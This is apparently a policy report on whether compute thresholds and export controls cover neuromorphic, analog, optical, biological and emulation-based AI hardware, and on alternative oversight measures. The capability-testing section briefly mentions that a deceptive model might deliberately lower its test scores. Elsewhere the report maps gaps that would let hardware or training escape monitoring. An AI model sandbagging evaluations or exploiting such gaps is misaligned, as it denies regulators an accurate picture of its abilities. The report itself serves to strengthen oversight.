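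Fifty years is also long enough for slow technologies to mature. Gallium nitride and silicon carbide needed twenty years to go from first device to foundry, so two technologies could develop at that pace, one after another. *Materials Informatics* gives ten years for more recent materials, which would leave time for five. Several technologies could also develop at the same time, and only one would have to succeed. Low and colleagues give a date in the late 2030s for Chinese EUV machines, which is early in such a period, so the existing chokepoints would be weakening as the alternatives improved. Scher and colleagues warn that hardware proliferation and looser supply bottlenecks become more likely the longer the world waits to reach an agreement. The same pressures would continue after signing unless the agreement also stopped the relevant hardware research.

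A state with a monopoly on advanced AI could use that AI to search for hidden projects, and it could develop unusual hardware itself to learn what to look for. Its researchers would probably discover many of the dangerous designs first. But an opponent would need only one working design that went unnoticed, so the state would have to keep its lead everywhere for as long as the monopoly lasted.

Early notice would help in either case. OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026, about two years after work on it began and six months before its planned deployment. TSMC would have known about the chip by November 2025. Even a regulator told on the first day would have struggled to install a new kind of tamper-proof meter in time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that such a control takes five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, and Jalapeño should reach large-scale production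 less than three and a half years after work on it began. The regulator would have had to delay the chip, or rely on sales records and inspections until the meter was ready.

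## Do current rules cover hardware that is not a GPU?

Whether a rule covers an unusual computer often depends on a few words in its definitions. For a training-compute threshold, the important word is "operation". For an export control, it may be "digital". Five cases test the wording: a spike that adds a weight to a neuron's total, a crossbar that multiplies using electric current, an optical chip that multiplies using light, a culture of living neurons, and a brain emulation running on ordinary accelerators.

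### What counts as an operation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act defines floating-point operations as mathematical operations or assignments involving floating-point numbers, which computers typically store as a whole number of fixed length multiplied by a power of a fixed base. For example, 0.15 in base ten is 15 × 10⁻².

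A simple spike on Loihi 2 fails this test because the chip stores its weights as 8-bit integers, and adding integers involves no floating-point numbers. Integer arithmetic on a GPU fails for the same reason. An analog current also fails, because it isn't a number in any format until a converter measures it. In the analog training method that Wu and colleagues simulated, two of every six operations stay on digital chips, and only those could count.

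Optical processors are harder to classify. Lightmatter's processor uses a format in which a block of whole numbers shares one scale. This fits the Act's description of floating-point numbers fairly well, so a regulator could argue that every multiplication counts as a floating-point operation, even though light performs it. The regulator could not make this argument about an optical chip that used plain integers.

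Living neurons perform no floating-point operations. The Act also defines an AI system as "machine-based", so people could dispute whether it covers a dish of cells on a chip. An emulation would run on accelerators that do floating-point arithmetic, but probably only fitting the model would count as training.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer developers two ways to estimate training compute. They can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the fraction of peak speed achieved, or they can work from the model itself, for example by assuming six operations per weight per token. The first method doesn't work for a chip without a FLOP/s rating. The second produces the same estimate on any hardware, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations whether it runs on a GPU or a crossbar. The guidelines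 could therefore count analog training that the Act's definition seems to leave out, but only the definition has legal force. Neither method works for a neuron culture, which has no FLOP/s rating and whose connections nobody can count.

The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk when its training falls below the threshold, based on its capabilities, number of users and other evidence. A model whose training counted as zero operations would therefore still be within the Act's reach. The Commission may treat the cost, duration or energy use of training as a sign of how much computation took place, though energy use would understate the computation done on hardware whose main attraction is that it uses less energy. Developers normally notify the Commission because a model meets the threshold, so officials would have to learn of a model below it some other way.

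The Act's unit, the floating-point operation, also causes problems before anyone trains a frontier model on unusual hardware. Heim and Koessler note that one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the compute total. A neuromorphic or analog machine could do some of that work sooner than it could do pretraining. The EU clearly wants to count this work, but a total measured in floating-point operations may not include it.

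### American thresholds

The 2023 US executive order used a wider phrase, "integer or floating-point operations", which covers the integer addition a spike triggers but not an analog current. Heim and Koessler write "operations" because most AI training uses floating-point numbers now but might not in future. In April 2024, Heim advised the EU to use "operations" too. The change would take almost no effort and would make clear that the rule covers digital spiking chips. It would not define what counts as one operation in a circuit that draws random samples or in a dish of cells.

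Several states have passed their own laws since President Trump revoked the order. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both kept the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

By December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the department's AI centre impose on companies "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Limits on the growth of capabilities would apply to a model trained on any hardware. A limit on inputs could also cover unusual chips, if the regulator thought to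 include them.

Another approach is to regulate by company. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act varied its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This avoids having to choose a unit of computation, but a start-up with a new kind of computer might be too small to face the strictest requirements. Other proposals still count operations. The investor David Sacks has described a draft written by Anthropic that would treat models above 10²⁵ floating-point operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If the draft uses that term without defining it more broadly, it would have the same gap as the EU's Act.

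### The export rule that used to name spikes and light

US export controls once dealt with unusual hardware much more directly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The entry was a category of advanced chips that exporters needed a licence to send to China. One paragraph of it covered analog computing units, and a technical note listed examples including artificial neurons, spiking units, photonics, analog memory and memristors, the resistive memory cells in some crossbars.

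Under the note, a unit performed 2*N* − 1 operations each time it updated an output from *N* inputs. With 512 inputs, that is 1,023 operations, equivalent to 512 multiplications and 511 additions. But every adjustable weight inside the unit also counted as an input, so a crossbar column with 512 inputs and 512 stored weights would have counted as 2,047 operations. For analog units, the exporter then multiplied trillions of operations per second by 8, as if every value were an 8-bit number. A chip needed a licence if the result reached 4,800 and the chip could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips.

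Under the old rule, exporters had to calculate a chip's speed as if every unit were working at once, so a spiking chip would not have scored lower even though most of its neurons are usually silent. Lightmatter's 2025 processor would have scored about 524 (65.5 × 8), a ninth of the limit, so the rule would not have covered it. An optical chip ten times as fast would have been covered if its connections were also fast enough.

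A year later, the bureau removed these paragraphs. Companies had complained that the calculation was unclear and that the rule never defined "operations". The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed that the rule was ambiguous and replaced the old score with total processing performance (TPP). The new entry applies to integrated circuits with one or more "digital processing units". Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau as saying that the new paragraphs expanded the scope of control. That was true for conventional chips, but the wording became narrower for purely analog ones.

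### How TPP treats unusual chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each is one multiplication and one addition, so the formula starts with a 2. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. A chip that does 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8, or 4,800, which is enough for control under 3A090. An H100 scores 15,840, more than three times that. The formula works equally well for integers and floating-point numbers, so it avoids the EU's problem.

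The entry's notes list GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors and several other types as examples of chips it can cover. But the entry covers these chips only if they have a digital processing unit and a high enough score. A chip that handled only simple spikes would score zero because it would never multiply. Loihi 2 multiplies its longer messages by the weights, so an exporter would need to calculate its score.

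The 2025 text doesn't specify what bit length to use for analog processing, although the 2022 rule did. Most practical analog chips have some digital circuits beside the analog array, which would satisfy the "digital" requirement. The formula adds up the performance of all processing units on the chip, and that seems to include the analog ones. But the formula depends on bit length, which a voltage doesn't have. An exporter could use the precision of the converters or the old assumption of 8 bits.

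The entry uses performance density, TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, to cover small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls under the strictest paragraph if its density is 5.92 or more. NorthPole has a TPP of about 1,700 and an area of about 800 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.1, so it falls under neither that paragraph nor the weaker one below it. A successor of the same size would fall under the weaker paragraph once its TPP reached 2,400, about 1.4 times NorthPole's.

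The area in this calculation includes only logic chips with non-planar transistors, the raised designs that manufacturers adopted at around 16 nanometres. Excluding older chips from the area can bring an optical computer under the entry. For example, a package might have a TPP of 2,000 and contain 250 square millimetres of modern control chips and 750 of optical chips made on an older process. Its density is 2,000 ÷ 250, or 8, so the entry covers it. If the optical area counted too, the density would be 2 and the entry would not cover it. If everything in the package came from an older process, the area would be zero and the density would be undefined. The only clear test left would be whether the package's TPP reached 4,800.

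Some parts of an unusual computer may need a licence even if the processor doesn't. Entry 3A090 controls high-bandwidth memory separately, whatever processor it is used with, and a large optical machine would probably need a lot of it. A lower-level entry in the 2022 rule, which restricted exports to far fewer destinations, included 8-bit analog-to-digital converters that produce more than 200 million readings per second. Lightmatter's processor makes about 500 million passes per second, so separate converters of that speed and precision would meet the description.

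### A rule about how the chip is made

Chip factories can't always tell how fast a customer's design will run. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that designers could misstate performance and that contracts might stop a factory from examining the design file. It therefore added a test based on the production process and the number of transistors, which manufacturers can check more easily.

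The test applies to factories that make chips for other companies and to the firms that package them. If they export a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better, or one with non-planar transistors, the bureau presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. Under the 2025 version, they could overcome the presumption in either of two ways:

- A designer that the bureau had approved or authorised could vouch for the chip's TPP and performance density.
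- The factory or an approved packaging firm could confirm that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, this limit was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

This test doesn't depend on how the chip computes. NorthPole has 22 billion transistors, so its manufacturer could have used the second route. Lightmatter's processor has about 50 billion, so a factory would have had to treat it as a controlled chip unless an approved or authorised designer vouched for it, even though its TPP is only about 1,050. The test doesn't cover hardware made with older processes, such as PACE's 28-nanometre control chip, the small resistive-memory chip made at 180 nanometres and the electrode arrays under neuron cultures. It also doesn't apply to a company that manufactures its own designs, as Intel does with Loihi 2.

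The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the presumption in November by leaving fewer ways to overcome it for designers in places where advanced AI chips require a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the change applies to designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depends on where the designer or its parent company is based. Such designers could never vouch for their own chips, so the change must restrict the option of showing that a chip has few transistors. A Chinese start-up might once have obtained a modest spiking chip from a foreign factory this way, but may no longer be able to.

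The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. But the rule applies to chips in 3A090 and related entries, which don't include NorthPole. NorthPole would therefore add nothing to a data centre's total, although it can run language models well.

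### "Neural computers" and "optical computers"

Export controls on unusual computers long predate concern about AI training runs. Entry 4A004 on the US control list, which follows an international list agreed by the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers neural and optical computers by type. It sets no minimum speed, so a laboratory device could qualify.

The legal definitions are narrower than the terms suggest. To count as a neural computer, a device must imitate a neuron or a group of neurons, and its hardware must be able to change the strength and number of its connections in response to earlier data. Loihi 2 probably qualifies because it can learn on the chip. NorthPole doesn't, because its weights are fixed. An emulation doesn't qualify either, since the changes happen in software on an ordinary accelerator. A culture of living neurons certainly changes its connections, but a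 lawyer might argue that it falls outside the definition because real neurons don't imitate neurons.

The rules define an optical computer as one that uses light to represent data and whose logic elements consist of optical devices coupled directly to one another. This definition fits the all-optical machines that researchers once hoped to build. Lightmatter's processor and PACE may not meet it, because they convert their results to electrical signals after each multiplication. The chips from MIT and the University of Pennsylvania that perform the nonlinear step with light come closer to meeting it, but they are far less capable.

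When the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the chip controls in 2023, it added paragraphs to nine older entries to cover equipment whose chips reach the limits in 3A090. One of those entries, 4A004, covers neural and optical computers, so a neural or optical computer containing a digital chip that powerful can also face the newer, stricter controls.

The older controls on digital computers show how a unit of performance can become useless. Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers with at least 64 bits. The score is the number of these operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors (which apply one instruction to many numbers at once) or 0.3 for others. A vector processor that does 30 trillion per second scores 27. The measure suited weapons simulations and weather forecasts, which need high precision,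 but AI doesn't need that precision. Google's first TPU multiplied 8-bit integers, so it would have scored zero, as would most of the neuromorphic and optical chips in the earlier sections.

The bureau made a similar choice as late as 2022, when it defined a supercomputer as a machine that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. IBM's NorthPole rack performs 115 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, which don't count under that definition. APP failed because the most important work moved to less precise numbers, even though it still ran on digital silicon chips. Officials needed another measure to track that work.

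### Where the draft treaty's clauses conflict

The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with the broadest prohibition, under which its parties would agree not to develop artificial superintelligence "by any means". It defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring abilities such as planning and learning, without mentioning any particular hardware. A training run is any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether or not it uses backpropagation. Inspectors would count FLOP both as 16-bit floating-point equivalents and in whatever format the machine uses, then take the higher figure, so the integer additions in a spiking chip would count.

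The definition of an AI chip is much narrower, including only integrated circuits made on a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. This limit makes sense for digital chips, because accelerators made on older processes are slow and power-hungry. It is less suitable for optical chips, which don't need such fine processes, or for analog memory, where cell quality matters more than transistor size.

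Suppose someone builds a large computer from the kind of resistive memory that researchers have made at 180 nanometres, with digital parts from equally old processes. Using it to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would break the draft treaty. If the result were a superintelligence, that would also break the treaty's main promise. Yet because the machine would contain no AI chips, its owner would not have to register it or move it to a monitored facility, and it would not count towards the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have no routine reason to visit it, so they would have to learn of it through an informant, an intelligence agency or the draft's controls on research.

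Few existing machines would escape the rules through this gap. Loihi 2 and NorthPole are both made on processes more advanced than 28 nanometres, and Lightmatter's control chips are well beyond that threshold. PACE's control chip is made at exactly 28 nanometres. The clearest exception is a neuron culture, which can't do anything dangerous.

An emulation poses the opposite problem. It would run on AI chips in a monitored facility, so inspectors would know about the hardware, but the broad clauses might not apply. The draft describes superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A copy of one scientist, run at normal speed, wouldn't meet that description. A thousand copies working together might, but no clause specifies how many it would take.

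### Are thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic chips?

The table shows how the main definitions apply to each case. "Chip entry" means 3A090, and the last column refers to the draft treaty's hardware limits, not its ban on superintelligence.

| Case | EU threshold | Chip entry, 2022 | Chip entry, 2025 | Entry 4A004 | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | Not counted if it only adds integers | Counted | Counted if the chip also multiplies | Covered if the chip learns | Covered at 28 nm or better |
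| Analog multiplication | Only the digital steps clearly count | Counted as 8-bit | Unclear | Covered only if the chip imitates neurons and learns | Covered at 28 nm or better |
| Pass of light | Depends on the number format | Counted as 8-bit | Unclear | Covered only if optical parts connect directly | Usually covered through the control chip |
| Neuron culture | Not counted | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful | Not covered |
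| Emulation | Counted if fitting is training | Accelerators covered | Accelerators covered | Not covered | Accelerators covered |

Kashif and colleagues conclude that compute-based thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware. The first row supports them on one point, because a model trained entirely with simple spikes could have an official compute total of zero in the EU. But nobody has trained a capable model that way. Their main example, NorthPole, only ran an already trained model, and a training threshold doesn't count that work on a GPU either.

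They also group American export controls with the rules that rely on FLOP. But those controls use TPP, which counts integer operations and so gives NorthPole a score. They describe FLOP as operations per second, but the thresholds in the EU Act and the 2023 order refer to the total over a whole training run. A chip that works slowly or in bursts can still reach those thresholds if it runs long enough.

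Kashif and colleagues are more persuasive about chips that keep learning. The EU's recital counts the computation a developer uses to improve a model before deployment. If a chip kept adjusting its weights for years after a customer installed it, that later learning would not be counted, even if every operation were floating-point. Changing "floating-point operations" to "operations" would not fix this, because the count would still stop at deployment.

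## What could be measured instead

Replacing "floating-point operations" with "operations" in a training threshold would extend it to digital spiking chips, but a regulator would still not know what to count in a dish of neurons. The regulator could convert whatever the hardware does into a common unit. It could also monitor how much work a machine does on a standard task, how much energy it uses, which factories and materials it comes from, who is developing it, or what the finished AI can do.

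### Operations of any kind

A broad definition of an operation would count every physical event that acts as a multiplication or an addition, whether it happens in a transistor, a current or a beam of light. For a crossbar, an inspector would multiply the number of cells by the number of reads per second, then double the result because each cell does one multiplication and one addition per read. A 512 × 512 array read 10 million times per second does about 5.2 trillion operations per second, or 0.5% of an H100's speed.

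Spikes are harder to convert. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of tests that researchers from more than 50 institutions designed to compare neuromorphic systems with one another and with conventional ones. For each network, they counted only the operations with a non-zero input and a non-zero weight. The table shows their results on two tasks.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary network | Spiking network |
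|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a spoken word | Accuracy | 97.1% | 93.5% |
| | Operations per one-second clip | 7.85 million | 73 million |
| Predicting a monkey's finger movements from its brain activity | Variation explained | 59% | 59% |
| | Operations per prediction | 3,836 | 276 |

The spiking network did nine times as many operations on the first task and was less accurate, but on the second it did a fourteenth as many and was equally accurate. No fixed conversion between spikes and multiplications could therefore make equal counts mean equal ability on both tasks. Weighting each operation by its energy doesn't solve the problem. With the earlier figures of 0.03 picojoules for an addition and 0.23 for a multiplication and addition together, the two networks would use nearly the same energy on the first task, but the spiking network would use about a hundredth as much on the second.

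An inspector also can't simply scale the count by the share of silent neurons. In an ordinary network that detects cars and pedestrians, 63% of the neurons' outputs were zero. The network still did 87% as many operations as it would have with no zeros, partly because a later step turned many of the zeros into other numbers. NeuroBench's count also leaves out the work of updating each neuron's running total, and the first version of NeuroBench has no rules for measuring analog hardware.

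Even a poor conversion into operations is much better than counting the computation as zero. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, and a frontier run takes around 10²⁶, so an estimate ten times too low would still put it over the limit.

More seriously, a count of operations doesn't show how well a developer used them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the fastest rate, one A100 would be able to match the ability of a model at the EU threshold with a week's training in less than three years, instead of the ten in the earlier example. Developers can also save training compute by building on earlier models or using more compute for inference, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo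 and Villalobos, 2025). The paper recommends that regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model, and that they take inference into account. None of the threshold rules compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches any duty to inference.

Some researchers therefore prefer "effective compute", which is the amount of compute an older method would have needed to match a new model's performance. If a new model takes 10²⁴ operations and the older method would have needed 10²⁵ to match it, the new model's effective compute is 10²⁵. This measure would account for better algorithms, but someone has to test the new model first, and researchers don't agree on which tests to use. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now.

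### Work on a reference task

A second approach defines a machine's capacity as its speed on a standard job, such as producing tokens from a particular language model at a required accuracy. The inspector would time the machine on that job and divide its speed by an H100's. This doesn't require knowing how the machine computes.

A rule based on a reference task would also correct the export-control score, which understates NorthPole's performance. A rack of 288 cards counts as about 30 H100s by TPP. It would count as about 150 H100s serving 16 users each, or more than 1,200 serving one user each, if judged by the tokens per second in IBM's test. The rule would have to specify the model, the number of users, the longest acceptable delay and the numerical precision, and manufacturers would lobby for the settings that suited them.

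NeuroBench is a useful precedent because it fixes the data and the scoring but lets each team solve the task in its own way. It has one track for algorithms, which researchers can test on any computer, and another for complete systems, where they measure speed and energy use. The algorithm track began with four tasks. Two are the spoken-word and finger-movement tasks in the table. The others are detecting cars, cyclists and pedestrians with a camera that records only changes in brightness, and forecasting a chaotic mathematical series.

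The spoken-word task also tests learning. A network first learns 100 words from five languages, then learns ten more words from a new language in each of ten rounds, with only five recordings of each word. After each round, it is tested on all the words so far. The ordinary network averaged 89% accuracy and the spiking one 75%. A regulator could use a similar but larger task to test whether a machine can train models as well as run them, for example by timing how long it takes to train a small language model to a given prediction error.

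A machine that can't do the task gets no score. A neuron culture, for example, can't run a language model, and neither can a chip with a different model wired permanently into its circuits. *Alternative Paradigms of Computation* (2021) compares very different devices using measures such as storage density and the power and materials each one uses per basic operation. But someone still has to decide what a basic operation is, which is the original problem. Owners could also slow a machine down during the test, so inspectors would need to check the result against the machine's design.

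### Energy and heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, so inspectors can look for either. They can read meters, ask the power company for records or photograph a building's cooling equipment in infrared. They don't need to know which chips are inside or decide whether the chips' operations count as floating-point, so they could detect a large data centre full of spiking or analog chips just as they would a GPU cluster. Other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, would show up too, so someone would still have to visit the site.

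Measuring power use could miss machines as efficient as the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably detect would power 500,000 brains. A thousand machines with a brain's ability and efficiency would draw 20 kilowatts, about as much as 16 average American homes. A power threshold low enough to catch one such machine would also cover many laptops.

No existing hardware comes close to that combination. NorthPole's advantage over an H100 was about ninefold in the fairer comparison, and Lightmatter's optical processor used more energy per operation than an H100. For now, power draw remains a good sign of a very large AI project. It will become a weaker sign as hardware improves, but the change would be gradual, whereas a count of floating-point operations can drop to zero as soon as a developer changes chips.

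### Is an efficient chip a dangerous one?

Kashif and colleagues propose a different energy measure, the joules a chip uses to produce one output on a standard test. They would require makers of AI chips for small devices to publish this energy per inference. Their example test is MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules per image for Loihi 2 and 10 to 30 for GPUs of similar accuracy, which is 4,000 to 12,000 times as much. This ratio is a poor guide to how the chips would compare on a large language model, because a network that recognises digits is so small that it would leave most of a GPU idle.

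The measure is also a poor indicator of danger. A wasteful chip running a model that can design a biological weapon would score worse than a chip that recognises 400,000 digits per joule, but it would be far more dangerous. Kashif and colleagues also suggest building energy ceilings into hardware, but an efficient chip could do more work than a wasteful one under the same ceiling.

Inspectors can use energy per inference to estimate a site's output if they also know its total power draw. Loihi 2 used 0.4 joules per token with a model of 370 million weights. If inspectors found a site full of such chips drawing 100 kilowatts, they could estimate that it produced up to 250,000 tokens per second with that model (100,000 ÷ 0.4). Regulators could also use published figures to identify new chips so efficient that power draw is no longer a reliable sign of how much computing a site does. Both uses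 are good reasons to collect the measurement, but it would not replace a compute threshold.

### The share of weights that change

Kashif and colleagues' second proposal deals with chips that keep learning after a customer installs them. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a connection. The regulator would have the chip report these flags at regular intervals and calculate:

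WTR = ΔW_flags ÷ W_total

ΔW_flags is the number of weights that changed during the interval, and W_total is the total number of connections. If a chip has a billion connections and changes 2 million of them over 1,000 inferences, the ratio is 0.002. Kashif and colleagues interpret a low, steady ratio as a sign that the model is mostly frozen. A sudden rise could mean the model is adapting to new conditions or that someone has tampered with it. The regulator could then have it slowed down or isolated. The chip would not have to reveal the weights, so the owner could keep the model secret.

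This addresses a gap, because an auditor's approval means little if the model has since changed substantially. But a low ratio is less reassuring than the proposal suggests. If the chip in the example changed a different 0.2% of its weights in each interval, it could replace all of them within 500,000 inferences without the ratio rising. Tracking the total change since the last audit would be safer.

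The ratio also counts every change equally. A tiny adjustment to half the weights might make no difference, while fine-tuning methods that researchers have simulated on analog hardware can teach a model a new task by changing a small set of added weights. Conductances in analog memory drift without any learning rule, so a model could change without raising a flag. Neurons in a dish have no flags. NorthPole, whose weights never change in use, would always score zero, even when running a dangerous model. A regulator could use the ratio to decide when to test a model again, but not to predict the result.

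### Factories, tools and materials

A regulator could define the relevant hardware by where it comes from. Inspectors would audit factories, follow shipments and look for unusual orders. Scher and colleagues would track AI chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation at a monitored site. Production would stop at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor.

This can reveal a project before its hardware is ever used. Barnett argues that tracking new AI chips is much easier than finding chips that manufacturers have already sold, and that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. This argument is strong for the most advanced factories but weaker for unconventional hardware, much of which older factories can make.

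To cover the new technologies, the watch list would need to include designers of neuromorphic chips, factories that adapt flash memory for analog computing, firms that package optical chips, large buyers of electrode arrays, and scanning centres with dozens of electron microscopes. Each group is small enough for a regulator to monitor. The list would be useless if it also included every 12-nanometre wafer, LED and bottle of culture medium, because other industries buy these in far larger quantities. A regulator wouldn't notice thirty wafers of NorthPole-like chips among them. Supply-chain monitoring also misses hardware that people already own, and it can't distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one on the same chips.

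### The developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI companies instead of particular models. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The regulator would use company accounts to check spending. A dollar spent on optical chips would count the same as a dollar spent on GPUs, so a company could not escape regulation by changing its hardware.

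They argue mainly that companies change more slowly than models. They compare AI with banking, where one failed process can make a safe product risky overnight, rather than with drugs, which don't usually become more dangerous after leaving the factory. They also list questions that make training compute hard to define, such as whether a developer should count a failed run that it had to restart, and whether all the compute for running a model counts as training if the model keeps learning in use. Answering yes to the second would push many popular models over any threshold, whatever their ability.

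The sample wording refers to "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" trained on large, varied datasets. A spiking language model would clearly fit, but a brain emulation might not, because its abilities would come from a scan rather than a dataset.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat firms under common control as one. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to developers who spend far less than the limit, and they admit they have no very good answer. This objection is especially strong for unconventional hardware. A company could spend $400 million on designing an unusual chip and still be less than halfway to the limit, and someone running a stolen model might spend very little. A secret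 government programme would not publish its accounts.

Tracking whom projects hire would catch some of these cases. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, for example, so a government that hired 50 of them would attract attention. Barnett makes a similar point about the small number of leading AI researchers, but warns that tracking people will work far less well once AI systems can do the research themselves. Companies are racing to build such systems, so tracking people may not remain useful for long.

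### Testing the finished system

The last approach is to test what the AI can do, whatever hardware it runs on. Heim and Koessler describe two main methods, benchmarks and red-teaming. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions used to compare models. In red-teaming, experts probe a model for particular abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Both methods could work on a model running on neuromorphic or optical hardware, and on an emulation if it could communicate. They would also identify a small model that had become dangerous through better algorithms.

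To prevent a particular harm, a regulator would need a standard that stays fixed as AI improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks. This definition applies to any hardware and is a sensible way to decide which companies to audit. But a system would no longer meet it after falling more than a year behind, even if the system could still help someone build a weapon.

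Tests can show that a model has an ability, but they can't easily prove that it lacks one. A small change in the wording of a question can change the result, and a developer or a deceptive model might lower the score on purpose. An emulated person could do the same or refuse to take part. Giving a model more time to think can also raise its score, so a test on slow hardware might miss what the same model could do on a faster machine. A neuron culture would be especially hard to certify because it keeps changing and dies within months.

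Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous abilities trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. Outsiders also can't test a system they don't know exists.

### Early proxies and late tests

Regulators care about what an AI can do, but they can't measure that until the AI exists. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the abilities of the resulting system, but they chose to limit operations because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. By the time a test reveals a catastrophic ability, it may be too late for a treaty meant to prevent it. Barnett points out that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and that no one knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

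The other measures are available sooner. Signs of a project can appear in factories years ahead and may appear in company budgets months ahead. A developer can estimate operations before training starts, and inspectors can test a new machine on a reference task before anyone uses it to build a model. Power draw is visible once the machine runs. But each of these is a proxy for capability, and its accuracy depends on the technology. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the same dilemma for AI in general, where training compute is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to risk, and data on how people use a model can be a good guide but is hard to collect.

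For ordinary accelerators, scaling laws relate training compute to capability. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could use these laws to predict roughly how big an advance a planned training run would produce, but argues that the kind of training they describe is coming to an end. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain, and changes so quickly, that thresholds are likely to fail. Unconventional hardware adds to the uncertainty because it has hardly any scaling laws of its own. The closest thing to one comes from Wu and colleagues' five small simulated models, which suggest that analog training might scale much like digital training.

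Defenders of thresholds reply that a proxy only has to trigger a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a filter. Heim and Koessler would use it to decide which models to test, then use the test results to decide what the developer must do. This answers much of the criticism, because a filter doesn't have to measure danger precisely. If it picks out a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary test.

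The reply works less well for hardware that the filter can't see, because a count that is off by a factor of three can still trigger a test but a count of zero can't. The reply also doesn't help with an outright ban like the one in the draft treaty, where crossing the threshold is itself the violation. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that rely on a proxy and fail. A training threshold would be a clear example if the count for a dangerous model were zero.

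Using several measures at once would reduce the risk of missing a dangerous project. Suppose three independent measures each detect 70% of dangerous projects, and any one of them is enough to trigger an inspection. Together they would miss only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but they would also raise more false alarms. If each measure wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless sites, inspectors could make up to 300 unnecessary visits. In practice, the measures wouldn't be independent, because a small, efficient machine might need few chips, little power and a modest budget. The best combination would therefore include measures that fail for different reasons, such as power draw and supply-chain records alongside interviews with researchers.

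The table shows which measures would give a regulator reason to look more closely at each of six systems. The first is a GPU cluster that could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in a year. The emulation is hypothetical. The small model has become dangerous through better algorithms and fits on the 16 H100s that the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities. The operations column uses the treaty's limits, and the energy column assumes a satellite search. The last column assumes that the regulator knows the system exists and can access it.

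| System | Operations | Reference task | Energy | Supply chain | Developer | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU cluster, 8,000 H100s | Yes | Yes | Yes, 10 MW | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| Neuromorphic rack, 288 NorthPole cards | Yes, about 30 H100s | Yes, about 150 H100s with 16 users each | No, 30 kW | Only if regulators watch 12 nm chips | Only if the owner is large | Yes, if it runs a dangerous model |
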